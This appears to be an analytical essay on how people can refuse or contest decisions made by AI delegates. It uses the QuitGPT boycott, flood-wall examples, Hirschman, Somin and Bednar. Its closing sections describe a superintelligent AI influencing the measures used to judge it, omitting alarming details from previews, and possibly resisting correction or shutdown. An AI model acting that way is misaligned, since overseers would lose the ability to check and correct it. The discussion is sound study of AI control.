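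Users who stay can sometimes help a neglected minority directly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) was inspired by readers on TikTok who deliberately interact with books by marginalised authors. It used data from the book site Goodreads to simulate groups who coordinate their ratings, and found that this significantly improved recommendations for people with niche tastes. A system designed to maximise engagement also benefited from the extra activity, so its operator might have little reason to stop the coordination.

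### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Mass cancellation threatens a company's revenue, so it can work before any retraining. The largest recent test began in January 2026 with QuitGPT, a campaign that urged people to leave ChatGPT, partly because of political donations by the president of its maker, OpenAI. Support grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War after its rival Anthropic had declined.

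Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, presents estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. Over four days, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Anthropic's Claude app more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

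The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less than the number uninstalling it. Daily users in the United States fell by 13% on 28 February, but that was a Saturday, when people may use it less anyway, and the number was down only 2% from the previous week. If few people normally uninstall the app, uninstalls can rise by a huge percentage and still involve a small share of users.

The campaign itself claimed larger figures. According to MediaPost, it said that 2.5 million people had taken some action, including 1.5 million who had cancelled paid subscriptions. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in late February, according to Dazed. If the claims are accurate, about 0.3% of users took part, but 3% of subscribers cancelled. At $20 a month each, those subscriptions would have brought in $360 million a year. Tom's Guide's *The 'QuitGPT' movement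 gains steam* pointed out at the time that the true number is uncertain, because people who announce on social media that they are leaving may be a vocal minority.

Even a loss of 3% is hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Among those who weren't also paying for Claude, 80.4% were still subscribed six months later, so about 3.6% left in an average month. The panel may have missed some cancellations, so the real rate could be higher. The campaign's claimed total is therefore smaller than a typical month's departures. However, those months include the boycott, and American subscribers may differ from those elsewhere.

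People who already had an alternative were more likely to leave. Among panel members who were paying for both services in December, 27.5% no longer had ChatGPT in June, a rate about 40% higher than among the others. They may have left because they could switch easily, or because people who pay for two chatbots are more inclined to compare them and drop one.

Claude gained customers, but the boycott can't explain all of the increase. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* cites card data showing that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. The number of new subscribers rose most steeply from late January through February, mostly before OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War. Anthropic had also released new products and was already getting publicity from its own dispute with the department.

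ChatGPT kept growing, reaching a billion monthly users in June despite a drop in paid subscriptions, according to AdNews' *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026). The lost revenue may have hurt OpenAI, but its systems still had plenty of users to learn from.

The people who quit made their reasons known. One-star reviews of the app rose by 775% on the day of the agreement, and more than 5,000 appeared on 2 March. But the subscribers most opposed to military work were probably also the most likely to cancel, so those who stayed may have fewer allies among OpenAI's paying customers the next time they object to one of its decisions.

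## Decisions that bind everyone and leave no exit

A subscriber who objected to OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War could cancel ChatGPT, but she would still be affected by whatever the department did with the software. Many public decisions also affect people who refuse to accept them, as when an AI sets the height of a flood wall, controls a city's traffic or helps a government decide whether to go to war.

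### How much one person can refuse

Decisions are non-excludable to different degrees, depending on how much of the result a person can avoid by refusing.

| Grade | Examples | What a refuser avoids | What still reaches her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Her own medical treatment | The treatment | Very little |
| Partly shared | Vaccination, traffic control | The injection, or the route the software assigns | Outbreaks, or congestion |
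| Fully shared | Interest rates, climate intervention, war | At most, her own part in carrying it out | Prices and jobs, the weather, the fighting |

Someone who thinks interest rates are too high can decline to borrow, but the rates still affect her rent and her employer's plans. A conscientious objector can refuse to fight, but a bomb may still hit his house. Some proposals for cooling the planet involve spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would change the sunlight reaching everybody.

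The grade also depends on who is refusing. A flood wall is fully shared among the households behind it, but if a country has 20 regions on separate rivers, one region can refuse an AI's plan while the other 19 accept it. Several proposed substitutes for individual exit work this way, by giving the choice to a larger group.

An operator may also bundle a decision that could differ for each person with one that has to be the same for everyone. Traffic software has to give all drivers on a road the same speed limit, but it doesn't have to store a record of where each of them went, so a driver can reasonably demand to opt out of the record.

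### Leaving the producer but not the product

Hirschman discussed this problem in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A parent can take her child out of a public school, but the child will still grow up among people whom that school educated. She can't avoid consuming the public good, or public evil, that she no longer helps to produce.

A customer who switches to another brand of toothpaste can forget about the old one, but an official who resigns over a war still has to live with the result, so she has to ask whether the war will go worse without her. That is a real reason to stay, but Hirschman distrusted it. The more disastrous a policy is, the more valuable even a little influence over it seems, so officials can always find a public-spirited excuse for keeping their jobs.

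Hirschman's main example was the American government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war stayed on, and their colleagues came to see them as the designated doubters, whose objections were predictable and could be discounted. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly greeted one aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman argued that such officials should be readier to resign in public protest, which combines exit with voice. A quiet resignation would have removed an opponent of the war without anyone learning the reason.

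The engineers and officials who run an AI delegate can resign in protest, an option most people affected by it don't have. If an engineer leaves and explains publicly that the software undervalues homes on one side of a river, she gives the people living there an argument they could not have found for themselves, though they still have to decide whether to believe her. This protection weakens as AI takes over the work of maintaining AI, because fewer people are left who could notice a problem and resign over it.

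### A loss that nobody sees

Suppose an AI sets one level of flood defence for a whole region. The level it chooses costs each of 3,000 households near the river $20,000 in extra damage, but moving away would cost each of them $30,000, so nobody leaves. An official who watched for departures would see no sign of the $60 million of harm the AI has done.

The harm could grow a good deal before anyone left. If each of the 3,000 households lost $29,000, the total would be $87 million, and staying would still be cheaper than moving. At $31,000 each, all of them would have a reason to leave. Real moving costs vary, so households would leave more gradually, but departures would still show only which households had lost more than the cost of moving, not how much the others had lost.

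The example also overstates how much exit helps, because it assumes that a household escapes the whole loss by moving. A homeowner may not. If buyers know about the flood risk, they will offer about $20,000 less for the house, so she will pay for the move and still bear the loss. Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, strongly favours moving as a way to choose one's government but accepts that it can't protect land and other property that can't be moved. Owners will usually need some other protection, such as central limits on what a regional government may do to them.

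The AI may still have chosen well. If its decision saves 100,000 other households $1,000 each, the savings total $100 million, which is enough to compensate the 3,000 households in full for their $60 million loss and leave $40 million. But full compensation requires someone to know the size of the loss. If the AI has estimated it correctly, it can arrange the compensation itself. If it has estimated only $2,000 per household, it won't learn of the error from departures, because there are none, but it probably would from a survey of a few hundred homes or a simple way to file a claim.

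### When refusing harms other people

When a decision is partly shared, people may be able to refuse it, but refusing harms others. Suppose each person with a disease would infect 15 others in a population with no immunity, roughly as with measles. Outbreaks die out only if at least 14 people in every 15 are immune. In a town of 100,000, that means about 93,300 people. If the vaccine works for 97% of those who receive it, about 96,200 have to be vaccinated, so about 3,800 can go unvaccinated. If 1,000 of those can't have the vaccine for medical reasons, the town can tolerate about 2,800 refusals.

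A few hundred refusals would therefore make little difference, while several thousand would bring the outbreaks back. A person who refuses can't tell whether she will be one of a few hundred or one of several thousand. The people who can't be vaccinated bear much of the risk, and they have no choice about it.

Refusal can also undermine a scheme that everybody wants. Suppose that a higher flood wall would cost $30 million and save each of the 3,000 households $25,000. If they all pay $10,000, each gains $15,000. But the wall protects everyone behind it, so any household could keep its $10,000 and let the others pay. If most do this, nobody builds the wall, and every household misses out on the $15,000. An operator who counted refusals would conclude that people didn't want the wall. Counting exits would also have misled the operator in the earlier example, where everybody was harmed and nobody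 left.

A serious danger to others can override a refusal here, as it can on the roads, but only if too few people would take part voluntarily. If 97,000 people in the town accept the vaccine without pressure, compelling the rest would achieve little. If only 95,000 do, officials could first try evening clinics or paid time off work. Compulsion can also be mild. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a city's order that adults be vaccinated against smallpox, but the penalty for refusing was a $5 fine, and nobody vaccinated Jacobson by force.

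The limit on opting out should cover only the part of the decision that people share. A region can make every household pay for the wall without also making them accept an AI's advice on where to live. Because households cannot opt out of paying, the region also owes them more say in the decision than it would if they could leave.

Opaque AI makes these limits easier to abuse. If only the AI can work out how many people must take part, it can justify almost any amount of compulsion by raising the number, and the people it compels can't fault the calculation. They could check it roughly against places with lower participation. If a town with 90% coverage has gone ten years without an outbreak, a claim that 96% is essential needs explaining. This check requires different places to make different decisions.

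### Moving to another government

In a 1956 paper, the economist Charles Tiebout compared choosing a town to shopping. If many towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, each household can move to the one it likes best, and its move reveals what it wants. His model assumes that people know what every town offers, can move freely and don't have to live near a job. It also assumes that no town's services affect people in other towns.

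Somin defends a looser version of this idea, often called foot voting. One vote has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, so a voter has little reason to study the candidates. Someone choosing where to live nearly always gets what she chooses, so she has good reason to find out about the alternatives.

Someone deciding whether to move also doesn't need to know why one place is better than another, only that it is better and will probably stay that way. A voter who doesn't know the cause of a problem may punish a government for something it didn't do and make matters worse. If homes stay dry in one region and flood in the next, a family can choose the dry region without understanding either region's software. Somin's best evidence is that about a million Black Americans left the South between 1880 and 1920 for less oppressive states. Most had little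 schooling, and Southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant, but they still learned that conditions were better elsewhere.

Moving costs are the obvious objection. Somin replies that 45% of Americans have moved between states at least once, and that households with incomes below $5,000 a year are twice as likely to do so as the general population. This shows that many poor people can move, but not that they could choose a government they liked, since some may have moved because they had lost a job or a home.

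Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, was less optimistic. Differences in income and wealth make some people less able than others to move away, and in the United States racial discrimination made that inequality worse. Hirschman blamed unequal access to exit for the growth of ghettos and the partial ruin of big cities.

Governments also respond to departures in different ways. In the late 1950s, about 15 in every 1,000 Irish residents emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. Irish politicians came to fear for the country's survival, and in 1958 they adopted a national economic plan without opposition. Emigration fell in the 1960s, although Britain's weakening economy may have been part of the reason. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop people from leaving for West Germany.

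Competition between regions can hurt people who stay. Somin thinks competition rarely leads governments to lower standards as much as critics fear, but accepts that they may exploit immovable assets to attract movable ones. For example, an AI delegate might offer a tax cut to a factory whose owners could go elsewhere, and pay for it by spending less on flood defences for riverside houses that can't be moved.

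Even when people can move freely and easily, moving helps only if a decision's effects stop at a border. A family can escape one region's flood policy by moving elsewhere, but it cannot move away from a change to the global climate.

### Leaving a decider without leaving home

Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that rights to leave should be as central to the design of a democracy as votes, and should supplement voice, not replace it. Such rights can be an easy and effective source of power, especially for people whose voice counts for little.

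This suggests separating out the parts of an AI's shared decision that people can choose individually. The region needs a single flood wall, but it could let each household choose between several assessors of flood damage, human or artificial, and pay the fee so that poor households had the same choice as rich ones. An assessor who consistently undervalued people's losses would lose clients. People would still have to use voice to contest the height of the wall, but they would have better evidence of the losses it had caused them.

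A *local opt-out* lets a whole community decline a decision that applies to its neighbours. Denmark, for example, has opted out of the euro. But it keeps its currency at a nearly fixed rate against the euro, so its central bank usually follows the European Central Bank's interest rates. The opt-out still has real value, because Denmark could end the fixed rate and set its interest rates independently.

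Local governments may instead get a right to object. National parliaments in the EU have eight weeks to argue that a proposed law deals with something member states should decide for themselves. If the objections represent at least a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes the best-known use of this procedure. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, which includes strikes, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments in the Council, so the case is weak evidence that the objections themselves had any effect.

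*Secession* goes further than either of these. Hirschman distinguishes it from emigration because people who secede stay where they are and detach from the larger group. It therefore suits owners of houses and land, who can take their property out of the AI's authority without moving it.

Water still flows across the new border, however. Suppose that 1,000 of the 3,000 households live upstream, secede and build a higher wall. They save $15 million, but the water that used to spread over their land now runs downstream and does $25 million of damage there. The secession has turned a decision that both groups shared into one that the upstream households impose on the others. Some of the upstream households may also be unhappy. If 600 of the 1,000 voted to leave, the other 400 now live under a government they didn't choose and still have no exit.

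### How a way out can weaken a promise

The option to secede can be harmful even if nobody uses it. Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, shows this with a model of a federation in which states gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In a common market, for example, every state wants to sell freely to the others while protecting its own industries.

The states can't see exactly who is cheating, only a rough sign of how much cheating is going on. When that sign passes a certain level, they all retaliate by cooperating less for a time. Retaliation hurts everybody, and bad luck can set it off even when nobody has cheated more than usual, but the fear of it keeps cheating down. In the simplest version of the model, halving the punishment doubles the amount of cooperation that each state withholds.

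A state that can leave a union can quit when retaliation begins instead of enduring it. The other states know this, so they have to make retaliation milder to keep the union together, and cheating then increases.

For example, suppose membership is worth 100 to each state in normal times but only 60 at the start of a period of retaliation. The states can raise the 60 by making retaliation milder, but to 75 at most.

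| Value of leaving | What happens | What each state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No state would leave even during retaliation, so the threat of it works | 100 |
| 70 | The states soften retaliation to keep one another in, and cheat more | Perhaps 90 |
| 80 | No effective punishment is mild enough to keep them in, so the union fails | 80 |
| 120 | Every state does better alone | 120 |

Bednar's states end up worse off when they could get 80 by leaving than when they could get only 50. They need promises from one another, and a moderately good exit makes those promises less reliable. In the game between a citizen and a ruler, a better exit never hurt the citizen, because the ruler was trying to take something from her.

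Bednar concludes that if leaving is worse than belonging to a thriving union, members should agree to make leaving as hard as possible, for instance with a constitutional ban on secession. This is compatible with the case for easy exit because the two apply to different relationships. The states in Bednar's model are equally powerful, equally able to leave and aware of what the union is worth. Regions along a river might be in a similar position, and could sensibly commit for 20 years to an AI-run flood scheme that would fail if any of them dropped out. A patient is not in that position with the AI delegate that decides her treatment, and she would gain nothing by making it harder for herself to leave.

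The model also gives every state the same exit option, so it can't represent a case where one rich region can leave easily and the others can't. That region might threaten to leave to get a better deal.

### Several delegates, or a time limit

A region can have only one flood wall, but it could ask several AI delegates how high to build it. If the delegates disagreed, residents would know that there might be an error. Residents could also vote to replace a delegate whose forecasts were repeatedly wrong.

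Agreement between the delegates would be less informative, because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. If the delegates disagree, somebody still has to choose. A majority vote would settle the matter, but the voters who lost would still live behind the same wall as everyone else.

A trial period gives people a later chance to refuse. In emergencies, the Roman Republic sometimes gave a dictator almost complete power for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within 16 days and resigned at once. Rost points out that this arrangement worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, belonged to their community and would have suffered if he had refused to step down. In the twentieth century, however, emergency powers often outlasted the emergency.

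A trial is also useful only if it can reveal a mistake. Suppose an AI builds a wall too low to stop a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one such flood during a five-year trial is about 5%, so the bad wall has about a 95% chance of passing.

People must also be able to reverse the decision. A central bank can undo a rise in interest rates within months, though not everyone who lost a job will get it back. Nobody can undo a war. Cooling the planet with reflective particles would require continual spraying, because the particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a few years. Stopping suddenly after decades would bring back the suppressed warming very quickly. Most powers are safer if they lapse unless people vote to renew them, but an automatic end to the power to spray could be the most dangerous part of the arrangement.

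### One delegate for the whole world

All these substitutes require another place, another decider or a later chance to choose. Suppose instead that a single superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person or institution, acts for the whole world.

| Substitute | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Moving elsewhere | Every destination has the same decider, and no other place shows what a different one would have done |
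| Choosing another provider | The alternatives all operate under the same delegate |
| A local opt-out | It doesn't keep out shared effects, and it lasts only while the delegate respects it |
| Secession | The new state shares the same atmosphere and economy, and faces a far more capable neighbour |
| Several delegates | There is no rival to consult or switch to |
| A trial period | People may be unable to tell whether the trial succeeded, or to end it if it didn't |

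Rost examines a more cautious arrangement, in which the AI has authority only over a defined area, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Humans can override or dissolve it, and must reapprove it at regular intervals. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. Even so, the limits would be hard to maintain. If the AI does everything better than human institutions, every local exemption looks like a waste, and people will have a reason to extend the AI's authority at each review.

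Rost disputes the idea that people can judge such an AI by its results without following its reasoning, as patients do with surgeons. Rost argues that the AI would change the conditions against which people would judge it, and could anticipate and influence the measures they used. If it reported that its climate programme had prevented 200,000 deaths, nobody could check the figure against a second planet without the programme.

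Human institutions usually have several checks that can fail separately. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation has met the target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that under a superintelligent AI these checks would fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge independently how well the AI is doing.

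That conclusion is partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to keep the usual checks working. It is uncertain whether a real AI would ever be that far ahead on every question. People can tell that their home has flooded without understanding hydrology, but they would find it much harder to know whether a different policy would have kept it dry, or whether they were bearing the damage to keep someone else safe.

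### Single commands and open-ended mandates

How much control people keep would also depend on what they had asked the AI to do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a *genie*, which carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, from a *sovereign*, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad goals, possibly over a very long time.

A genie told to raise a flood wall by half a metre would do so and stop. People could then inspect the result and decide not to give another command. A sovereign told to protect the region from floods might raise the wall, buy up farmland, relocate two villages and divert the river without needing further permission. People who objected would have to interrupt it, which is much harder than withholding a command.

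*Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, notes that the two differ only slightly. A genie told to keep the world's climate stable for the next century would keep working for a hundred years before it stopped. Only a narrow command limits the AI, so people would need to specify the place, the period and the permitted methods as well as the goal.

A genie also gives whoever commands it the power to refuse. The 3,000 households by the river gain nothing from its pauses if a distant minister gives the orders and is happy with the results. Either kind of AI could describe its plans before acting, which would give the households something to object to. But the guide points out that any preview has to leave out most of what will happen. An AI that has misunderstood what people value won't know which details would alarm them, so it may leave those out. Having people approve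 each step would also slow an AI down, perhaps so much that a less supervised one would overtake it.

### What is left for voice

People who cannot leave can contest a decision only by objecting to it, and staying does not mean they consent. Being trapped can lead people to protest together. They cannot stop buying water, for example, so a sharp rise in its price may provoke a protest. But an AI that made decisions for the whole world and ran the farms, factories and police might not need people's support, and so might ignore their protests.

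The delegate might still learn from the people its decisions bind. The households by the river know how the floods have harmed them, and a delegate acting in their interest can respond by paying compensation or raising the wall. People can also vote on aims without understanding methods. For example, they can say whether they would pay more tax to keep an old riverside village, even though they may not know how high the wall should be.

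Telling the AI to stop is also a form of voice that needs no argument, but it works only if the AI obeys. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, even when it has reasons to resist. Rost doubts that anyone can yet guarantee this in an AI capable enough to get around its constraints. Such an AI would have to accept its constraints willingly, which requires engineers to have given it the right values, or have a design that no amount of intelligence could defeat, which nobody has demonstrated.

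As with AI that replaces people's work, people can best set terms before the handover, while they can still refuse to appoint the delegate. They could limit the delegate to one river for ten years, keep some human engineers running the pumps, and set aside money for the households the wall doesn't protect.
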